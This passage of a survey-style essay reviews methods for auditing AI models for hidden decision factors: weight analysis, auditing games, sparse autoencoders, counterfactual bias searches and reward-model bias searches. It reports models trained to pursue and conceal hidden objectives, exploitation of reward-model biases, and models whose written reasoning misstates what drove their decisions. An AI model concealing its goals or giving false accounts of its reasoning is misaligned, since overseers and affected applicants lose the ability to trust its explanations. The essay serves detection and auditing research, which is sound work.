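The first two rows exclude incoherent answers. The coding model still wrote insecure code 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the blocked part cannot have been the insecure coding itself. The political result is weaker. The rate was 33.6% before any fine-tuning, so blocking the strongest part prevented a little more than half of the shift.

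These experiments show that the strongest part can carry an unwanted factor, but the researchers knew each factor in advance and chose data that plausibly met their assumptions. An auditor who didn't know the factor would have only a list of numbers to interpret. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) interpreted such lists by running a million chat transcripts through three fine-tuned models and collecting the ones that matched each singular vector most and least. A language model then described what these transcripts had in common. For Qwen 2.5, 26 descriptions mentioned emojis, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama 3.1. On 50 new prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

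As far as Zhong and Raghunathan know, nobody had documented this habit before. But the method can find only behaviour that appears in the transcripts, so it would miss a habit triggered by a secret phrase unless someone had typed that phrase. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its own weights have changed, so no transcripts need to be collected. In early tests, this approach identified behaviours that depended on a trigger phrase and were hard to detect by prompting alone.

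### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective to test what auditors could find. The model was first trained on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. Reward models are trained on human preferences to score another model's answers, and those scores guide that model's training. Further training taught the language model to exploit these biases and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

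The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This is evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much the model's internals contributed, because the teams with the weights could also search the training data, where documents describing the biases were an obvious clue. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent later uncovered the same hidden goal.

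An open replication clarifies the comparison with prompting. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents as the original model and tried two simple black-box methods. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, and the other has it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. On the original model, these methods revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively. On the replication, they worked until the researchers trained the model to hide its objective, after which their success rate fell to nearly zero.

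The researchers then used an existing sparse autoencoder for Llama, which had not been trained on the documents about biases. They ranked its features by how active they were at the start of the model's answers and looked at the top 20. Feature 30277 was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimals, recommended films or told people to vote. It was also active on the documents that described the biases. It is surprising that one feature was active for all of these habits, because they have little in common except that the model had learned to associate them with reward.

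It is less certain that an auditor would have recognised the feature. The researchers knew the biases and could see the pattern, but in ordinary text the feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology. They acknowledge that they would need to run a new auditing game to tell whether it would have helped a team.

*AuditBench* tests this question on a larger scale, with 56 models that each hide one of 14 behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, made ten guesses at the end of each run, and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which uses a second model to write many opening passages for the audited model to continue. This tool doesn't examine the model's internals. Tools that do helped with some models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average in the most favourable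 group, but they reduced it slightly in models with stronger training against confessing.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped in one group of runs, where the hidden behaviour was opposition to AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour once in 16 runs by chatting, eight times with the features, and 14 or 15 times with some other tools. In another case, the features pointed to the format of programming contests, which was close to the hidden habit of writing code that passes only the given tests. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and missed the habit. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might make better use of the same evidence.

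### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Other researchers doubt that sparse autoencoders capture the right features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than logistic regression on the model's original activity. They often did worse in eight tests where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a similar result in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and their team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

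In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. Someone who wants to detect basketball players already knows the concept and can train a classifier for it directly. An auditor looking for unknown cues needs a list of concepts to choose from, which logistic regression doesn't provide. Peng and colleagues point to successes in finding unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on news headlines. They also argue that unreliable features matter less in a search, because an auditor who has found a concept can relabel the data for it without using the feature.

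This distinction is useful, and it suits an audit in which features supply only candidates, but it doesn't explain all the negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders for a discovery task, looking for spurious correlations. The results looked promising until the researchers tried simpler methods, which did about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in their work.

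A search can also fail because the autoencoder hasn't learned the relevant features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were all known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore look fairly good by its reconstructions and still miss most of the true features. Real activity may be easier or harder to separate into features than artificial data, but Peng and colleagues' distinction doesn't address this problem, because the failure is in discovery itself.

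Other methods share sparse autoencoders' weakness on shifted data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question has an answer. A few still worked on new kinds of question, but most did not, and ordinary classifiers trained on the model's activity sometimes failed too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes such failures to models representing more concepts than their activity has dimensions, so both sparse autoencoders and classifiers can fail when familiar concepts appear in a new combination. In its toy example, a trained sparse autoencoder could not recover the active concepts, but calculating them separately for each input did.

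A misleading feature wastes the time an auditor spends testing it, but a missing feature leaves a cue undiscovered, and later testing cannot recover it. Sparse autoencoders are therefore a reasonable source of candidates alongside simpler methods, but a search that finds nothing does not show that a model is sound.

### Deciding whether a named feature is illegitimate

The right name for a feature can be uncertain even when the feature clearly affects the output. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The sentence doesn't reveal the doctor's sex, but the Spanish translation needs a gender, and the model writes "el doctor". Suppose that one neuron causes the masculine form, and that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Those data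 can't show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. In the first case the model is guessing sex from profession, and in the second it is applying ordinary grammar. An auditor would need sentences about female doctors and male nurses to tell which is happening.

Even when a feature's name is clear, someone has to decide whether the model should use it. For offensive comments, BEE's list includes "hypocrisy", "troll" and "hate", and for water birds it includes lakes and swimming. A moderator might want a filter to use the word "troll", and birdwatchers use habitat to identify birds. Part of that decision happens before anyone sees the list, because BEE uses a language model to delete phrases that it labels as related to a class. If it deletes a phrase wrongly, the auditor won't see that phrase.

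How often a feature occurs also doesn't show whether a model should use it. A sign that appears on the X-rays of only 3% of patients with a disease may be almost conclusive evidence of it. Chen and colleagues' rule would flag that sign as suspicious, although a doctor would want the model to use it, but not a hospital tag that appears on 95% of the X-rays. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues leave the decision about a singular vector to "domain-informed judgment". A radiologist can supply that judgment for an X-ray. To decide whether a model should use the tone of a loan application, a lender needs to hear from both an expert in lending and the applicants who would be refused.

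## Using a language model to propose and test hidden decision factors

Companies rarely let outsiders examine a model's weights. An auditor who can only submit applications may still see more than the decision, because a language model can write out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. If the model relied on an applicant's name or tone, the auditor might hope to find that in the chain of thought.

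### What the written reasoning leaves out

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models on hiring decisions. They changed only the name and pronouns on IT workers' résumés, so that the same person appeared to be Black or white, and male or female. The models then decided whom to interview, under instructions not to discriminate.

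The gaps between groups were small with a plain prompt but grew when the researchers added realistic details. For Mistral Small, adding a description of the employer from its careers page raised the gap between Black and white candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across all settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning, even for 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed. One of these came from a technician with a military background, and neither of the model's explanations for it looks suspicious by itself. The model called the candidate "interview-worthy despite some format issues" under the name Tamika Williams, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because of its "outdated resume format" and the candidate's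 lack of experience at modern technology companies.

Karvonen and Marks also found directions representing race and gender in the internal activity of four open models. Neutralising these directions reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, which is good evidence that the models relied on race and gender rather than some other difference between the names.

The study could reveal only the effects of factors its designers had chosen to vary. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated both choosing the factors and testing them. Their method searches for "unverbalized biases", which are factors that shift a model's decisions in one direction by more than chance explains, but that the model rarely cites as reasons. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

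### From 30 applications to a list of candidates

The method needs a collection of inputs and permission to query the model, but no weights, training data or correct answers. It therefore differs from UNMASK, which also has a language model propose cues but discards any that don't correlate with the labels in a dataset. Arcuschin and colleagues applied it to three tasks. The first used 1,336 résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study, for an IT job at Meta. The other two used 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The procedure has six steps:

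1. **Cluster the inputs.** One model turns each application into a vector, and an algorithm sorts the vectors into ten clusters. The program draws three applications from each cluster, so that the sample of 30 is varied.
2. **Propose factors.** OpenAI's model o3 reads these 30 applications and lists factors that might sway a biased person. For each factor it describes one edit that adds it and one that removes or reverses it.
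3. **Write counterfactual pairs.** A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, applies both edits to the applications.
4. **Check the pairs.** GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per factor on a five-point scale for whether anything else changed. A factor stays only if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5.
5. **Drop factors the model already cites.** The audited model decides on a sample of the original applications, and GPT-5-mini reads its reasoning. A factor cited in more than 30% of the responses drops out.
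6. **Test the rest.** The audited model decides on both versions of each pair, starting with 200 pairs per factor and adding more in stages. If the two decisions differ, the pair has flipped. A factor drops out if the model cites it in more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

Across the three tasks, o3 proposed 647 factors. Removing duplicates left 556, and the check on the pairs left 321. Because o3 never sees the audited model's decisions, it can't base its proposals on chance correlations with them. The auditor can therefore test the candidates on the whole collection instead of holding half of it back.

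### Counting the flips

The method tests each factor with McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips in each direction. Suppose a lender's auditor tests 2,500 pairs of loan applications, with and without some cue:

| | Approved without cue | Rejected without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with cue | 1,400 | 210 |
| Rejected with cue | 118 | 772 |

The cue raises the number of approvals by 210 − 118 = 92, which is 3.7% of 2,500. The 2,172 pairs that didn't flip don't enter the test. If the cue had no effect, the 328 flips should divide about evenly, with 164 in each direction. McNemar's statistic measures how far they depart from that:

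(210 − 118)² / (210 + 118) = 92² / 328 = 25.8

Without a real effect, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. If the auditor is testing 50 factors, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.1%, so the statistic must exceed 10.8. The result of 25.8 is still clearly significant, since chance would produce a value that high less than once in two million tests.

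Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Applied to the same totals, the z formula for comparing selection rates gives 2.7, short of the 3.3 that a 0.1% threshold requires. That formula treats the two sets of applicants as unrelated people, so ordinary differences between applicants count as noise. All the effects reported in the paper passed the corrected test, yet a third have confidence intervals that include zero. This is because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for independent groups, which makes them too wide for paired data.

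Some flips happen by chance, because the audited models generate text partly at random and could give different decisions on the same application if run twice. A single flipped pair is therefore weak evidence, even if its two explanations look revealing. In the invented example, 118 pairs flipped against the general trend.

Testing every factor on every application would be expensive, so the method stops early in two situations. One is when the evidence for a factor is already overwhelming. Checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely, so the method uses the O'Brien-Fleming rule from clinical trials, which sets a very high threshold at first and lowers it as data accumulate. With 50 factors, the statistic must exceed 10.8/t, where t is the share of pairs already tested. Halfway through, the invented cue would have about 105 flips against 59 and a statistic of 12.9, well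 below the required 21.7. After 70% of the pairs, the statistic would be about 17.8, above the required 15.5, and testing could stop.

The program also stops testing a factor when continuing looks futile. Once the factor has at least 25 flipped pairs, the program simulates the remaining ones many times and drops the factor if its chance of reaching significance is below 1%. Together, the two rules saved about a third of the total cost.

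The correction limits the chance of at least one false alarm to 5% in each run, which tests one model on one task. Arcuschin and colleagues made 21 runs, so about one of them may contain a false alarm.

### What the search found in seven models

The researchers audited seven models released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Gemma 3. The table combines factors that test the same thing in different ways, such as changing a first name or a pronoun.

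| Task | Favoured version | Models | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Speaks Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Correct English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Loans | Ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Female | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
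| Admissions | Ethnic minority | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

The paper counts 52 biases with an average shift of 3.4 points, but they amount to 31 combinations of model, task and kind of cue. Of these, 25 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, attributes that an auditor would probably have listed anyway. All 25 favour women or minorities, as in Karvonen and Marks's study. This may be because safety training overcorrects for discrimination, but the researchers have no direct evidence for this.

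Claude Sonnet 4 showed the largest shift in the loan task. In one pair, the applicant was a janitor with an income of $156,564, described as Caucasian in one version and African American in the other. The model rejected the white applicant, and its reasoning described the income as a sign of "potential fraud or misrepresentation", but it approved the Black applicant, with reasoning that described the same income as a "strong income level". Its reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs where the decision changed.

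The other six combinations involve Spanish, correct English and formal tone, which earlier audits of these tasks had not covered. The lender whose model relies on an applicant's tone was invented, but both Gemma models did approve more loan applications when the language was formal.

QwQ favored Spanish speakers in its hiring decisions, so Arcuschin and colleagues tested the effect of Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, using 200 pairs for each combination of model and language. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests that the models respond to an association with an ethnic group rather than to language skills in general. But Mandarin had a strong effect on one model and little on the others, and none of the results passed the full procedure.

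The new cues also seem task-specific. Formal tone made no significant difference to hiring, and Spanish made none to loans, so an auditor who has tested a model on loans can't assume that the same list of cues will work for hiring.

### Reading the effect sizes

Arcuschin and colleagues probably undercounted the biases, because their strict tests suppress borderline results. They say this also makes their effect sizes lower bounds, but the effects that pass a strict test tend to be ones that chance has exaggerated, as with the worst cluster in a search for errors.

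In a smaller experiment that supports this caution, the researchers rewrote the edits for nine hiring factors three times and tested each version on Gemma 3 12B. The direction of the effect never changed, but one measure of the preference for women was 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. The search had reported four of the factors as biases, and their effects averaged 1.6 points. The other five, such as willingness to relocate, had not reached significance, yet their effects averaged 2.0 points. Factors the search does not report may therefore matter as much as those it does.

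This is because the test is strict. With 1,600 pairs, a fifth of which show a flipped decision, and a significance threshold of 0.1%, the method has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 4.6 points. It will usually miss a shift of 2 points, which would still affect 20 of every 1,000 applicants.

The filter for cited factors excludes even larger effects. Correct English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points in a hiring test, but the search did not report it because the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning. Living near the job raised the rate by 20 points and was left out for the same reason. In the admissions task, between 62 and 69 of the 79 factors were removed before any pairs were tested, so their effects are unknown. An auditor looking for harmful correlations should also test the cited factors and report them in a separate list.

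The filter can also miss biases that a model explicitly denies. Grok had few unverbalized biases and none in admissions, largely because its responses mention demographics so often. For one factor about race, 67.5% of its responses to the original applications did so, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions, its responses sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The paper's definition counts such a dismissal as citing the factor. If a model writes that ethnicity is irrelevant and then decides differently because of it, the filter removes the case, even though the stated reasoning would badly mislead a reader.

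### Planted biases and repeated runs

To check the method, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by adding instructions to its prompt. They planted biases in both directions for each of 20 factors from the loan task, for example favouring men and then favouring women. In half of the 80 tests, the instructions told the model to apply the bias secretly and never mention anything related to it. In the other half, the instructions told it to state the preference openly.

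The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%), always in the right direction, and filtered out all 40 open ones. In the six cases it missed, the decisions had shifted significantly, but GPT-5-mini misclassified related words in the reasoning as an admission of the bias.

The 85% probably overstates how well the method would find a bias that nobody planted. The instructions told the model to always approve one group and always reject the other, which should shift decisions by far more than 3 points. The 20 factors also came from the method's own list of candidates, so this tested the later steps, not o3's ability to think of the right factor.

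A single audit may miss factors that repeated runs would find. In five runs of the whole loan audit of Gemma 3 12B, each with a different random seed, a preference for one gender appeared in all five, correct English and formal tone in four, and minority ethnicity in two. The runs' findings did not conflict, so an auditor with the budget should repeat the search and combine the lists of factors.

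GPT-5-mini reads the reasoning fairly reliably. Its judgments matched the labels two of the researchers had given on 84% of 100 responses, and it more often reported an admission that wasn't there than missed a real one. The exact 30% limit matters fairly little, because models tended to cite a factor either very often or hardly ever.

The whole project cost $5,043, or about $97 for each of the 52 reported biases. The researchers estimate that auditing one model with 100 factors and 1,000 applications would cost roughly $90 to $550, depending mainly on the model's price.

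### Why the hand-designed study found larger gaps

Using the same résumés as Karvonen and Marks, the search rediscovered the preferences for women and Black candidates, but it found gaps of only 3 to 5 points, well below the earlier maximum of 12. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the difference to the chain of thought, which their method always requires. Karvonen and Marks had found that asking three leading models for reasoning removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

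Karvonen and Marks tested the same few cues in many settings, whereas the automated search tested many cues in one setting per task. An auditor who used only the automated search could miss a cue that matters when an employer becomes more selective. It makes sense to search widely in one setting, then test any cues found there in the other settings where the company will use the model.

Results from 2025 may also not apply to later models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models and found no demographic effect that remained after correction.

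### Incomplete reasoning and misleading reasoning

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that any short text must leave out much of a model's computation, so when a model's reasoning omits a factor, it may only be incomplete rather than hiding the factor. The researchers gave small models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. But for one model, the chance that at least one response mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% when the researchers sampled 16 responses to the same question.

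This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning deceptive, but it doesn't help an applicant much. A model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its responses would have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent samples, but an applicant normally receives one decision. The gain from extra samples also depended on the type of hint. The other two models stayed below 50% when the hint was the professor's remark, and extra samples made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers.

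*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) points out that planted hints have become less informative because recent models often ignore them, and tests newer models with more natural influences. In one experiment, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly failed to disclose this influence.

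In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell above or below some threshold. Claude models often revised their estimates until the good cause would get the money, while writing that they were ignoring the bet. Qwen models showed a similar bias but often explained it. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

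In the giraffe case, the reasoning goes beyond omission and contains a false statement about how the model reached its answer. In either case, written reasoning can suggest a cue for an auditor to test, but the absence of a cue is no evidence that the model doesn't rely on it. Training a model to reason at length may not change this. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ with a standard model built from the same base, and both cited about 97% of the factors that influenced their loan decisions.

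### Factors nobody proposes

The search can't test factors that o3 doesn't propose. o3 is instructed to consider what might sway a "malicious or biased human", which probably steers it towards familiar prejudices and away from oddities that only a language model would respond to. The results mostly concern gender and ethnicity, which is consistent with this. Because o3 is given only 30 applications, it may also miss a rare feature, just as an auditor who reads a few explanation maps may miss a rare tag.

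One remedy is to show the proposer how the audited model behaves. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system in which an investigating model reads 30 responses to the same prompt and flags anything unexpected. It then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs after each. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. A proposer that saw only the prompt would be unlikely to suggest the input names as a factor.

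A CHIVE investigation costs only $1 to $2, but the method suits large effects on particular prompts. With 30 responses, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so a shift of 3 points would go undetected. The method also relies on something odd appearing in the responses, and a single well-argued loan refusal would not look odd. The two approaches therefore miss different cues. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest an evolutionary search, which would repeatedly refine successful proposals and discard the rest, as another way to widen the list.

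### Edits that change more than one thing

The check on the pairs removed 235 of the 556 factors, or 42%, because the edits had changed something besides the intended factor that could affect the decision. For example, the editing model added achievements to make a résumé longer and deleted years of experience to make a candidate seem younger. It sometimes replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year community college degree to lower the prestige of a candidate's university.

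Removing these factors avoids false conclusions but leaves the factors untested. The hiring audit left age untested for this reason, although age is one of the grounds in Derek Mobley's lawsuit over Workday's screening software. An auditor who needs to test age would have to write better pairs by hand, perhaps by changing only the year of graduation.

Some flawed pairs also pass the check. In the paper's example of a preference for formal tone, the casual applicant wants to "take a nice vacation" and "just relax", while the formal applicant wants a holiday that will let "my family and me" recharge. The formal version also adds a family, and the model may have responded to that. An average over many pairs is less affected by such additions than a single example is, unless the editing model tends to make the same addition each time. Auditors should read a sample of the flipped pairs and repeat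 the test with edits that avoid any other changes they find.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) measured how much such extra changes can matter. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in descriptive words, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. Five language models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average for the male versions. The researchers then separated the two kinds of change on 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

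This gap runs in the opposite direction from the one in interview decisions. The studies used different models and edits, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that a test of one decision may not predict the result for another. An employer that uses a model both to choose candidates and to suggest salaries needs to test both uses.

### Legitimate factors and proposals from people

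A factor can pass every test and still be a reasonable basis for a decision. An employer may have good reason to value fluent Spanish in a public-facing job, even though the Meta job description didn't ask for it. Correct English seems less relevant to whether someone will repay a loan. The method can't establish whether a factor is reasonable because it has no data on job performance or repayment. Arcuschin and colleagues say a detected factor should lead to further auditing and is not in itself a finding of discrimination.

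People who know the task or live with its consequences can help with that judgement and add to the list. The auditor can direct o3 towards certain kinds of factor, or replace its list entirely. Each proposal needs a name, an edit that adds the factor, an edit that removes or reverses it, and a description of what would count as citing it. A panel member who fears that a lender penalises informal writing could supply a few sentences in the style applicants actually use, which would probably make better pairs than casual English written by a language model.

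These proposals should have their own pre-specified test instead of joining a long automated list, because a longer list makes the significance threshold stricter. In an attempt to replicate an earlier study of demographic bias, the researchers tested 281 factors on Gemma 2 9B, so the Bonferroni correction required a p-value below 0.00018. The model approved loans 1.8 points more often for African-American applicants (p = 0.002) and 2.2 points more often for women (p = 0.003), but neither result was significant. If those two factors had been on a separate list of ten, chosen before anyone saw the results, the threshold would have been 0.005 and both would have passed.

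The auditor can divide the accepted risk of false alarms between the two lists, for example 2.5% for the panel's proposals and 2.5% for the language model's. With five proposals from the panel and 50 from the model, the threshold for each of the panel's factors would be 0.5%, ten times as lenient as the 0.05% for each of the model's. The panel has to submit its list before the automated results arrive, because a proposal made in response to them would not be an independent guess.

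## Finding what a reward model wrongly rewards

If a lender's model relies on an applicant's tone, the harm is limited to that model's own decisions. A reward model can pass an unintended correlation on to other models. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers for which a person has chosen the better one. In the usual design, called a Bradley-Terry model, the rewards r₁ and r₂ of two answers give the probability that people prefer the first:

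P = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

When two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer either one. A reward advantage of 1 raises an answer's chance to 73%, and an advantage of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit the choices people made. Ravuru and Srivastava found that in parts of one preference benchmark, the chosen answers tend to be longer or more heavily formatted. A model trained on data with this pattern can learn to reward length or formatting.

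A language model trained with a reward model writes several answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward model wrongly gives slightly higher scores to answers with a certain feature, training reinforces that feature in every round, and it can become a habit. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained a model to exploit such biases, but a model can also learn to exploit them by accident.

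### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accident of this kind. ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later versions mentioned goblins and other creatures even more often. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a separate reward signal. When the company compared answers to the same tasks, the signal favoured those with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. Because these answers were not counterfactual pairs, one that mentioned a goblin might have deserved its high score for being playful. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the signal applied only to answers written with them. OpenAI thinks reusing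 the model's own answers as training examples helped the habit spread.

The company removed the signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a reward for flattery or false confidence could spread in the same way, so it makes sense to audit a reward model before training anything on it.

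### A search that refines its own guesses

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated such an audit. They call a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list, an attribute. To measure its effect, they make counterfactual pairs of answers to the same prompt and average the difference in reward:

bias strength = average of (reward with the attribute − reward without it)

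A positive bias strength means that the reward model gives higher rewards, on average, to answers with the attribute, but this preference may be reasonable. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, therefore judges which answer in each pair is better. An attribute counts as a bias if its strength is above zero and the judge picks the answer with the attribute in less than half of the pairs, counting each tie as half a win. Suppose an attribute changes the reward by +2.0, +1.0 and −0.6 in three pairs, and the judge picks the answer with the attribute once. The bias strength is the average change, 0.8, and the judge's rate is 0.33, so the attribute would count as a bias if larger samples confirmed both figures.

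The search covers one topic at a time, because a reward model's preferences can depend on the subject. The model the team audited was indifferent to lists over a broad mixture of prompts (a strength of 0.02) but strongly preferred them in how-to guides (2.30). For each of 20 topics, language models wrote a set of user prompts. The search then went through these steps:

1. Six open language models of different sizes answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
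2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposes attributes. The researchers reverse the scores first, so this model looks for faults in the answers that the reward model actually liked. They don't mention reward models, because it might then just list biases it had read about.
3. GPT-5-mini adds each attribute to existing answers and changes as little else as possible.
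4. The reward model scores the pairs, and the attributes with the lowest bias strength drop out. The judge compares the remaining pairs, and the attributes it likes best drop out.
5. The program keeps the 16 attributes with the best combinations of high bias strength and low approval from the judge. It favours those that no other attribute beats on both measures.
6. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search returns to step 3.

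The search starts with 64 attributes and adds 16 × 4 = 64 new ones in each of four further rounds, so it proposes 320 per topic.

To guard against edits that change more than the intended attribute, the researchers tested the surviving attributes on new pairs from held-out prompts, using three rewriting models from different companies (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). An attribute passed if the pooled results were significant for both the reward model and the judge after a Bonferroni correction. The researchers then removed duplicates and kept only attributes that people would find undesirable.

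### From typing errors to triple spaces

The strangest bias came from questions about political events and politicians. One of the sampled answers contained a typing error, which led to this series of proposals:

| Step | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
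| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so a search that kept only attributes that raised it would have dropped this line immediately. They probably survived because the judge so strongly favored answers without them. Adding extra spacing made the effect positive. The last step roughly halved the measured effect but produced an attribute that the judge almost never preferred. Each score comes from a small batch of prompts, so the differences between steps are imprecise. On the final test prompts, triple spaces raised the reward by between 1.00 and 1.27, depending on the rewriting model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an advantage of 1.2 means the reward model predicts a 77% chance that people will prefer the oddly spaced answer.

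The researchers then tried triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect ranged from +2.37 for requests to confirm a conspiracy theory to −3.68 for workplace emails. It averaged only 0.07 across the topics, so an auditor who pooled all the prompts would have found almost no effect.

### What the search found in a leading reward model

The audited model was Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard benchmark for reward models at the time. Its developers had already tested it for known weaknesses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an average score of 92.8 on a test of whether reward models can judge substance when answers differ in style, compared with 64.7 for a predecessor of the same size. The search still produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Of these, 10 replicated on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. The ranges in the table cover the three rewriting models.

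| Topic | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official or agency without a source | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
| The AI's consciousness | Explains terms in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% |
| The AI's consciousness | Claims to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% |
| Political opinions | Opens by claiming to be objective | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36–41% |
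| Political opinions | Triple spaces | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Calls the user's vigilance responsible | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encourages the user to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical behaviour | Adds steps for reporting it | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12–33% |
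| Unethical behaviour | Lists mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

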